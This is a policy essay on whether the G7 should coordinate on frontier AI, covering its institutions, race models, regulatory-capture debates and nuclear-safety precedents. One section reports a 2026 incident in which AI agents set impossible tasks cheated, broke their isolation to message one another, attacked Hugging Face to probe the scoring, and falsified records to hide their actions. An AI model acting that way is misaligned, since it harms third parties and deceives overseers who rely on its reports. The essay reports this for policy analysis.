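# G7 coordination on frontier AI development: the case for joint action and the obstacles to it

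## The G7 and what coordination on frontier AI would mean

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of industrial democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part in its meetings. In 2023 Japan, as chair, started the Hiroshima AI Process, through which AI developers voluntarily report how they manage risk. By 2026 much of the group's work on AI concerned frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

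A few American companies build most of the leading AI models, but all the G7 countries face the same dangers from them. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network works as well in Lyon or Osaka as in Ohio. The other six governments therefore share the risks of a technology whose makers answer mainly to the US government, and they also depend on that government for access. When the G7 leaders met at Évian in June 2026, they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

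### How the G7 works

The G7 began as a response to the oil crisis of the 1970s. Leaders of six countries met at Rambouillet, near Paris, in 1975, and Canada joined them a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others excluded it over its seizure of Crimea.

The G7 is not based on a treaty. It has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2025). The presidency does the work of a secretariat and passes to a different member each calendar year. The country that holds it hosts the meetings, pays for the preparation and decides which outsiders to invite. It also sets the priorities and tries to build consensus, as the French Treasury's *France’s G7 Presidency in 2026* explains. The EU attends every summit but never holds the presidency, because it is a bloc of 27 countries and not a single nation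 (Malay Mail, 2026). France held the presidency in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027, so the government of the country where most of the leading AI developers are based will soon decide how much of the group's time goes to them.

G7 members usually decide by consensus, so any one of them can keep a sentence out of a common text. One way around this is to write many short texts on subjects where members agree. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that the 2026 summit was the second in a row to end without a final joint communiqué, but IDDRI, a French policy institute, counted nine consensus documents from it. Another way is to issue a chair's statement, in which the presidency describes the discussion in its own name. The G7's most detailed text on frontier AI, from October 2026, is a chair's statement, which is weaker evidence of agreement than a declaration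 that every minister has adopted.

G7 decisions are not legally binding, even when all members agree. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* says their value lies in their political weight, because the members are large enough that other countries and international organisations follow their lead. Members comply "modestly" with their summit commitments, and better on trade and energy than on other subjects, according to *What are the G7 and G8?*, an overview from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group.

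The group has had more lasting effect where it set up a body to carry on the work. The French Foreign Ministry credits it with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, though a government that holds the presidency is not a neutral judge of the G7's achievements. Some want to do the same for AI. *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with G7 counterparts in September 2026 about founding an international organisation for AI safety.

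G7 leaders meet for only a few days a year, so their representatives, ministers and officials do most of the work. Each leader's personal representative, or "sherpa", negotiates the summit's texts in advance. In 2026 the sherpas held their second meeting in March, according to a timeline by the G7 Research Group. Ministers meet separately in seven tracks: foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital affairs, environment and home affairs. Below them, officials and experts sit in almost 60 working groups.

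Work passes between these levels in both directions. In 2026 the digital ministers adopted a declaration on AI in Paris on 29 May, before the summit. In the G7 leaders' statement (2026) of 17 June, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier models further, and asked the cyber expert group, a working group of financial authorities, to improve information sharing. The digital ministers met again online on 20 October to follow up.

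Working groups produce the mildest texts. In an October 2025 statement, the cyber expert group encouraged governments to monitor AI, work with companies and academics, and act early on the cybersecurity risks that AI may pose (HM Treasury, 2025).

By the October meeting, the ministers had also run into an organizational problem. Responsibility for frontier AI is split among at least four G7 groups: one for digital policy, one for national cybersecurity agencies, one for financial authorities and one under the foreign ministers. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the ministers considered a special high-level group to connect the four, including during serious, fast-moving incidents that involve all of them. They treated it as one option among several and did not decide to create it.

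### Development, internal use and release

A developer is a company or laboratory that trains a frontier model. Training means running large amounts of data through the model to adjust its parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes a great deal of processing power, or compute, which specialists often count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

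Once a model works, the developer's staff can use it internally to test it, write code and do research on the next model, long before anyone else has access. Release means making the model available outside the company. Customers usually reach it through an app or a paid connection, and the developer can still change it or switch it off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, and the developer cannot take them back.

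A government can act at each of these points. It can require notice of a large training run or limit the compute it uses. During internal use, it can require monitoring, incident reports or access for inspectors. At release, it can require tests, attach conditions, delay the release or refuse permission. Afterwards, it can order the developer to fix or withdraw the model, though withdrawal comes too late for an open-weight model.

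But only some governments can do all of this. Training and internal use happen on the developer's premises and in its data centres, where the home state has authority but foreign regulators mostly do not. Other governments directly control access to their own markets, which gives them influence over release. Most of the G7 can therefore influence training and internal use only through agreement with Washington or with the companies.

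In October, the digital ministers discussed measures that developers could take throughout a model's life, explicitly including before it reaches the market, as 春夏冬 reported. The wording does not require developers to take these measures.

### The risks that the G7 names

In the G7 digital ministers' declaration (2026) of 29 May, the ministers recognised that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyber attacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They also mentioned design flaws and security weaknesses, but not loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. The chair's statement in October repeated the May list and added unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control.

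Neither text mentions nuclear weapons. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, along with cyber attack and loss of control, but this declaration, dated 9 November, is not a G7 text. Canada and France were the only G7 members among its first signatories, although it remained open to others.

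In July 2026, between the May and October meetings, an incident made loss of control much easier to picture. AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The agents were programs that use a model to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for a total of six days, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared in August.

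OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave one another messages through shared software, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up the work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments, and on 11 July the effort grew into an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents. The apparent purpose was more to find out how the automated scoring worked than to steal the answers. The agents' recorded reasoning shows them joining in even while noting that the attack lay outside their task. Wijk and colleagues also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents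 had made small falsifications to disguise what they were doing.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers wrote that this removed almost nothing important to their conclusions. The data lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and there was so much of the rest that the researchers relied on AI tools to read much of it, tools they describe as often unreliable. The exact counts therefore deserve some caution, but the broad course of events does not depend on them.

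The case does not fit neatly into the G7's list. It was a cyber attack, but no malicious person was behind it. It meets the first half of the definition of loss of control, because the agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions. Whether it meets the second half is less certain, because activity died down once many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the researchers could not establish why so many ended together.

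According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A government rule that takes effect only at release would not have covered it, even though the attack damaged another company.

### Five degrees of coordination

Governments can mean different things when they promise to coordinate. The table ranks five forms of coordination by how much each government would give up.

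| Degree | What the seven would do | What each would still decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sharing information | Tell one another about risks, incidents and test results | Everything else |
| 2. Common standards | Use the same definitions and methods for measuring risk | Whether to test, and what to do about a bad result |
| 3. Joint testing | Test models together, or accept one another's tests | Whether to allow a release |
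| 4. Agreed release conditions | Allow a release only if the model meets shared conditions | What developers may train and use internally |
| 5. Agreed limits on development | Cap or slow the training or internal use of the strongest models | How to enforce the limits at home |

Most of what G7 members accepted in 2026 belongs in the first two rows. At Évian the leaders agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies", as quoted by the G7 Research Group. The digital ministers had already promised talks on making different frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare. In the Paris call, Canada, France and the other signatories went a little further by agreeing to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository.

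The leaders' phrase "impartial evaluations" points towards the third degree but leaves open who would do the evaluating. *G7 France*, a volume prepared for the Évian summit, includes a more definite proposal, under which members would accept one another's pre-deployment assessments of high-risk AI agents in areas such as autonomous cyber defence. This mutual recognition requires more trust than a joint test does, because a government would rely on work that its own experts had no part in. It also comes close to the fourth degree. If Japan accepts a British test as sufficient for a model to go into use, the two countries have in effect agreed on a condition for release.

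Nothing in the 2026 G7 texts reaches the fourth or fifth degree of coordination. 春夏冬 observed that the October discussion was about managing frontier models across borders, not stopping their development.

The higher degrees of coordination depend on the lower ones. Governments can hardly agree to block models that fail a test before they agree on the test, and a limit on training does little if nobody can check who is keeping to it. But a higher degree does not always give more protection, as the July incident shows. Even strict release conditions, the fourth degree, would not have covered a prototype that was never going on sale. A plain duty to report incidents, the first degree, could have brought a warning to all seven governments within days, provided that it covered internal use. Joint testers might have found the hole in the agents' isolation beforehand, but only if OpenAI had let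 them examine its internal systems as well as its products. So any proposal for coordination has to settle both how much the governments give up and how early in a model's life the agreement begins to apply.

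## Why acting together could beat acting alone

Each government gives up some freedom to decide for itself when it coordinates with others, so advocates of coordination have to show that the seven would do better together than alone. They rely on four arguments: harm from frontier models crosses borders, competition pushes states and developers to cut precautions, separate national rules give developers a reason to move or to withhold products, and governments have more leverage over a developer with seven markets than with one.

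### Harm that crosses borders

In August 2026, Andrew Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Bailey is the governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. Financial firms depend on a handful of technology providers, so an attacker who finds one weakness may be able to use it in many countries. Bailey added that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models (Reuters, 2026, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*).

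This justifies joint action only if the government that could stop a release cares more about its own losses than about its neighbours', and the neighbours can't easily protect themselves, for instance by repairing their software in time. Bailey's letter is also a forecast of what AI may do, and the damage so far is small. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes the economic damage as minimal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

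The main objection is that the state where a developer is based, the host state, may suffer enough itself to act without an agreement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears of cyber attack led Washington to restrict or delay access to frontier models twice in the summer of 2026, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. No G7 text required Washington to do so. Spillovers therefore justify joint action only when the host state's own share of the damage is too small to make it act.

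### One month's delay in invented numbers

Suppose a developer has a model ready to release, and the host state could hold it back for a month while experts fix its worst flaws. The numbers in this example are invented and in arbitrary units. The delay would cost the host 4 in lost business. It would avoid expected damage of 10, of which 3 would fall on the host and 7 on its six allies.

| | Cost of delay | Damage avoided | Net result | Net result if the allies pay the host 4 |
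|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 4 | 3 | −1 | +3 |
| Six allies together | 0 | 7 | +7 | +3 |
| Whole group | 4 | 10 | +6 | +6 |

Acting alone, the host would release the model immediately, because waiting would leave it 1 worse off (3 − 4 = −1). But waiting would make the allies 7 better off, so the group as a whole would gain 6. If the allies paid the host more than 1 but less than 7 to wait, both sides would be better off.

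The allies could compensate the leader with something other than money, perhaps research, testing staff or promises to buy the model later. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on technology races, models a similar exchange in which the leader provides the compensation. The side that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Let p be the chance that an outsider releases an equally capable model during the month anyway and causes the same damage. The delay then prevents only 10(1 − p) in damage on average. The group gains only if this exceeds 4, so p must be below 0.6. A deal becomes harder to reach well before p gets that high. At p = 0.5, the group's total gain is only 1, and the payment must fall between 2.5 and 3.5. If the host also loses a further 2 in market share whenever the outsider releases first, p must be below 0.5 for the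 group to gain.

The example also shows why the allies might need to organise. If their losses are split evenly, each ally loses about 1.2. With p at 0.1, the host needs at least 1.3 to agree, but each ally's share of the avoided damage is only 1.05. No ally would pay the 1.3 alone, and each would prefer that the others pay it.

### Competition and cut precautions

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two rivals does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both slow down. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described their industry in similar terms. Their petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, arguing that "intense competitive pressure" stops any company from slowing alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*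 (2026) reports. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* counts 1,224 signatures. Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom", and even a critic, Karpf (2026), agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the present race for market share and investors' cash is a recipe for the worst outcomes.

Still, some companies slowed down on their own in 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach and that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them, and that those companies then became much more interested in it. Amodei is an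 interested party, and he still considers the race to the bottom "very real". A company acting alone seems able to withstand a delay of a few weeks, but it is much less clear whether it could withstand one of many months.

Congress could bind most of the leading developers without the other G7 members. The best argument for acting together is that it can lower the chance of another developer releasing the model first. If the United States acts alone, a developer in any other country might do so, including one in Britain, France or Canada. If all seven members act, only developers outside the group could, though that includes developers in China, the country that opponents of slowing down mainly cite.

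### What the race models show

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to work out how far rivals would cut safety in such a race. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with all values equally likely. The team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.

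The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Under three different assumptions about what the teams know, Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own.

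When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that trims its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is s × e × ε/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the extra risk in that case lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

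When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams expect to win and can be careful, while weak teams take more risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the level of enmity between them.

*Everyone knows every capability.* The leader's safety level s now depends on the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by more than Δ. Its project would then succeed with a probability just under s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it. Overtaking is not worthwhile for the runner-up if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s at Δ/e, again up to 1. When the gap is tiny, the leader takes almost no precautions.

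The formulas give these chances of disaster for some sample settings:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

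These are not forecasts for real AI, but the pattern is informative. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. It is usually highest when every team's capability is known to all, though not when enmity and μ are both low, as in the last row. More competitors usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 10). In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

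Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, two states race for a powerful military technology, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on a number m, called decisiveness. State i wins with probability exp(mkᵢ) / [exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)], where kᵢ is its capability minus its safety level. A state that leads by 0.1 in k wins about 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

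More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning. The effect of open information also depends on how decisive the race is, measured by m. States relax when they learn they are far apart but cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. The value of m is probably low in early research, when nobody knows what will work, and high in the last stretch before a clear goal.

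The paper's historical cases show both effects. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4, so reliable information might have prevented that race. But the public launch of Sputnik showed Washington that a close rival had just moved ahead, and sped up the American satellite programme. The paper uses these cases as illustrations rather than tests, and concedes that decisiveness is hard to measure.

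Risk in a technology race also rises when safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Each side then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. Frontier AI looks like this kind of race because even an unreleased prototype can do damage, as one did in July.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, which would reduce either enmity or the number of competitors. But enmity among G7 governments is already low. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that Washington would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. In their model, a democracy is also less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. An agreement among G7 countries could ease the commercial race between their companies, but it would not cover the more hostile race with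 countries outside the group.

Sharing information is the least demanding form of coordination, but in the models even this can backfire. If governments publish test scores showing that two developers are nearly level late in a decisive race, both have more reason to skimp on safety. That result applies to information about capability. Neither model covers information about danger, such as a warning that agents have found a way out of a common type of test environment. That kind of warning need not reveal who is ahead. Both models also leave out binding agreements, so they describe what happens without coordination better than what coordination would achieve.

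### Separate rules and joint leverage

If one G7 country requires strict tests and another does not, a developer might move work to the second country or sell its products only there. Governments that fear this have a reason to weaken their own rules, and a common rule would remove that reason. The argument assumes that moving or giving up sales in the stricter country costs a developer less than complying, and that governments would weaken their rules to keep developers.

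There is little evidence that AI companies would leave a country because its rules were strict. *Behind the Curtain* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, rather than face a patchwork of state rules or rival national regimes. They evidently find many sets of rules burdensome, but that does not mean they would leave. Data centres are hard to move, and a company that leaves a rich market loses it to competitors. Launching later in a strict country is easier than leaving, though its government may think the wait worthwhile.

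In 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, at one point to US nationals only, according to Reuters. This prominent case of withheld AI did not involve a developer avoiding foreign rules. Identical safety tests in all seven countries would not have helped the other six if the US government was unwilling to let foreigners use the model at all.

The argument from leverage is stronger, because a developer can give up one mid-sized market more easily than seven rich ones. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and would use access to frontier models and markets to enforce compliance.

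But a threat to shut a product out works only if the governments would go without it, and much of the harm would fall on their own hospitals, banks and software companies. Under Altman's plan, a forum led by Washington could also withhold models from a country that fell short of its standards, so the six other members might lose access themselves. Joint market power helps those six most when the United States shares their aim.

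### The case against common rules

All four arguments assume that the common rules would be good. Countries with different rules can notice and avoid one another's mistakes, but the G7 would lose that comparison within the group if all seven members adopted the same rules. If they had all agreed in 2025 to test models only before release, they would all have missed the prototype behind the July attack.

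Joint mistakes are also slow to correct, because the G7 works by consensus and each member must then change its own law. A draft American bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier model. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council and formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, asked in an October post whether that was still the frontier (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). If all the G7 countries adopted an outdated threshold, each of their legislatures would have to replace it.

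Different national rules also serve as experiments, and there is plenty left to find out. The three company leaders cannot agree on a design even among themselves:

- Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release from its first day, like the US aviation regulator.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, with voluntary reviews that could later become mandatory.
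- Altman's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Everybody would learn more if three G7 countries each tried a different approach to frontier AI than if all seven chose one now. But a failed experiment with a frontier model may harm people in countries that never agreed to it.

Countries could keep some variety by agreeing on a minimum and differing above it. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, propose a common safety baseline and a few cross-border "sandboxes", in which small groups of countries would test how their different systems work together. Financial regulators already run cross-border trials of new products through the Global Financial Innovation Network. This approach answers the worry about lost experiments fairly well, but all the countries would still share any mistake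 in the baseline.

Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Partly for this reason, he wants to slow development but not stop it. The worked example included only the host's loss of 4. If the allies also lost 6 through late treatments and reduced output during a month without the model, waiting would bring no net gain. A short delay for a specific repair is therefore much easier to defend than an open-ended one.

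### The charge of regulatory capture

In late November 2026, Sacks charged that Amodei's plan for frontier AI legislation amounted to regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, often by keeping out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as saying that testing and auditing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab's product is a single family of models. He thinks they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

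The economic argument is sound but incomplete. A hypothetical $5 million audit would be a minor expense for a company with sales of $50 billion but would ruin one with sales of $10 million. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require. Common G7 rules could add to startups' disadvantage, since one that could not afford to comply would be unable to move to a member country with looser rules. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, raised a related concern in *The Wall Street Journal*, arguing that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions".

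Some of the replies concern which models a law should cover. The three company leaders say they want to regulate only the small class of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, which would leave most startups alone. Sacks accepts that some of the draft bill's ideas could be reasonable if they covered only true frontier companies, but argues that the threshold as written will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Lawmakers could narrow this disagreement, for example by raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper. That would not satisfy safety advocates who also worry about small models, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, but Sacks's objection about costs grows stronger as a law covers more of these models.

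Other critics also distrust the companies, but see that as a reason to regulate them. Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. If the danger is regulatory capture, the remedy may be rules that the companies did not write. A company can profit from a rule that is also worth having, so Amodei's motives matter less than who pays, which models the rule covers and who can change it.

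Sacks, who called the fears about AI "a panic" in a CBS interview, has an alternative to an approval regime. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports the view that developers should ensure safety themselves. Product liability, a company's legal duty to pay for the harm its products cause, would hold them accountable, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

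The worked example shows why liability is worth considering. If the developer bore the 4 that a delay costs but had to pay for all 10 of the expected damage, it would hold the model back voluntarily, and the G7 would have nothing to negotiate. But 7 of the 10 falls abroad. Victims in Lyon or Osaka would have to prove what caused their loss, win in court and collect from an American company. The company would also need enough money to pay, and Amodei fears that a swarm of more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Covering that much would require insurance or public backing. Cross-border liability would also require coordination, because the seven countries would have to enforce one another's judgments.

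## Nuclear safety as a precedent

Governments have already dealt with cross-border liability for nuclear accidents. Two treaties from the early 1960s let victims seek compensation from a plant operator in another country, and a 1988 protocol linked the two systems. But the Soviet Union had joined neither treaty when its reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, so farmers elsewhere in Europe who lost crops and milk had no claim under them.

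People who want international rules for AI often cite nuclear institutions as a model, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957. Sam Altman suggested an AI equivalent in 2023 (The Star, *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI*, 2023). In New Delhi in February 2026, he again called for "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). That July he wrote that an international forum could guard against commercial pressures "that can lead to unsafe racing" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as precedents in September 2025 (UN News, 2025). Demis Hassabis has also cited the IAEA as an example, but by July 2026 he preferred something like FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers (Axios).

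Other people draw on nuclear history to argue for going faster. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. A commission that advises Congress had already recommended a programme on that scale to acquire advanced AI.

### Three regimes under one name

"An IAEA for AI" can mean several things, because governments control nuclear technology through three separate regimes.

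| Regime | Purpose | Main instruments | If a state falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Keep civil nuclear material out of bombs | Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspections | The IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council |
| Safety | Prevent reactor accidents and limit the harm | Conventions of 1986 and 1994, IAEA standards | Other states ask questions and recommend changes |
| Export control | Deny equipment to states that might build weapons | Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | Suppliers can refuse to sell |

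The IAEA has its strongest powers in safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and IAEA inspectors check their accounts of nuclear material. The inspectors work with a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). Even here the agency depends on governments to enforce its findings. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

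In reactor safety, the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly advises. It publishes standards that governments may adopt and sends expert teams to power stations when governments invite them. Altman's forum would combine expert risk analysis, which is a safety function, with supplying the technology only to those who follow the rules, which is closer to safeguards and export control.

### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

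The history of the nuclear safety treaties starts with the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, although that accident did not itself produce a treaty. A valve stuck open while the instruments wrongly showed that it had closed, and part of the reactor core melted. Crews at plants in Ohio and Switzerland had already handled the same fault, but the staff at Three Mile Island had never heard of either case. Stephen Burns, a US nuclear regulator who worked on the response, tells this history in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018).

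Governments responded with voluntary measures. In 1981, OECD members approved a shared system for reporting incidents, and in 1983 the IAEA extended it to its own members. The United States also sought a convention on emergency help, but the talks produced two sets of guidelines instead, which the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985.

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and the outside world first learned that something was wrong from radiation readings in Sweden. The G7 leaders were about to meet in Tokyo. Japan, West Germany and Italy wanted to discuss nuclear safety, but the US secretary of state, George Shultz, did not want Chernobyl to dominate the talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Nations Vow to Raise Nuclear Issue in Tokyo* (1986).

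On 5 May 1986, nine days after the explosion, the G7 leaders adopted the *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident*. They criticised the Soviet government for withholding information and urged states to agree "with the least possible delay" on a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, building on the IAEA's guidelines.

They were much easier on themselves, declaring that "each of our countries meets exacting standards". Japanese diplomatic records described in The Japan Times (2017) show that Japan, as chair, had references to "radiation" and "concerns" removed from the draft to protect its own nuclear programme. An official who took part recalled that nobody in the government or the industry thought Japan's plants might be dangerous too.

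The IAEA sent the statement to all its members the next day, at Japan's request. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country was open to better arrangements for notification, assistance and plant safety. Experts began drafting in July, and on 26 September the IAEA's members adopted two treaties, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and the other on emergency assistance.

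The G7 deserves some of the credit, because it asked for a specific treaty and pointed to a text negotiators could start from. But the treaty needed Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union was a member of the IAEA, not the G7.

Burns gives three further reasons for the speed. Negotiators left out the hardest subject, safety standards for the reactors themselves. They could work from existing guidelines that followed the Three Mile Island accident. And they used language so loose that states could largely decide how to comply. Carlton Stoiber, a nuclear lawyer whom Burns quotes, said the result was full of "weasel words".

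The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) imposes a fairly narrow duty to notify. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must follow up with the cause, the likely course of the release and the protective measures it has taken. Reporting any other accident is optional. A government may supply information in confidence and may opt out of the treaty's binding dispute-settlement procedures.

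The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties to the convention. The convention has also gained practical arrangements that its text barely outlines. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), published by the agency and the IAEA, describes an IAEA emergency centre that operates around the clock, a manual on who contacts whom, and regular exercises. One exercise, in May 2005, simulated a serious emergency at Romania's Cernavodă plant. The G7 has no permanent staff to run anything similar.

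### Paying for safer reactors

By 1992 the Soviet Union had broken up, and dozens of its reactors stood in countries that could hardly afford to make them safe. At their Munich summit that July, the G7 leaders offered these countries a joint programme that would start with safer operation, quick technical repairs and stronger regulators. In the longer term, the countries and their donors would consider replacing the least safe plants and upgrading newer ones.

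Donor governments gave much of the help directly, but the G7 also backed a common fund to fill the gaps. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which invests mainly in former communist countries, opened this fund, the Nuclear Safety Account, in 1993. The account's early grants totaled roughly €250 million and paid for safety work at plants in Bulgaria, Lithuania, Russia and Ukraine.

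The donors wanted closures in return, and these came slowly. Bulgaria promised that its four oldest reactors, at Kozloduy, would close in the late 1990s if it had replacement power by then. It closed two in 2002 and the other two at the end of 2006, hours before it joined the European Union, which had made closure a condition of entry. The same condition led Lithuania to shut two reactors at Ignalina and Slovakia to shut two at Bohunice. Ukraine closed one Chernobyl reactor in 1996 and the last working one in December 2000, after signing a memorandum with the G7 and the EU in 1995. In all, the four countries closed ten reactors. Russia accepted money for improvements but kept its own Chernobyl-type reactors running, and did not retire the first of the large ones until 2018.

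The work at Chernobyl itself cost much more. A second fund, which the G7 helped start in 1997, paid for a steel arch over the ruined reactor, at a cost of about €1.5 billion.

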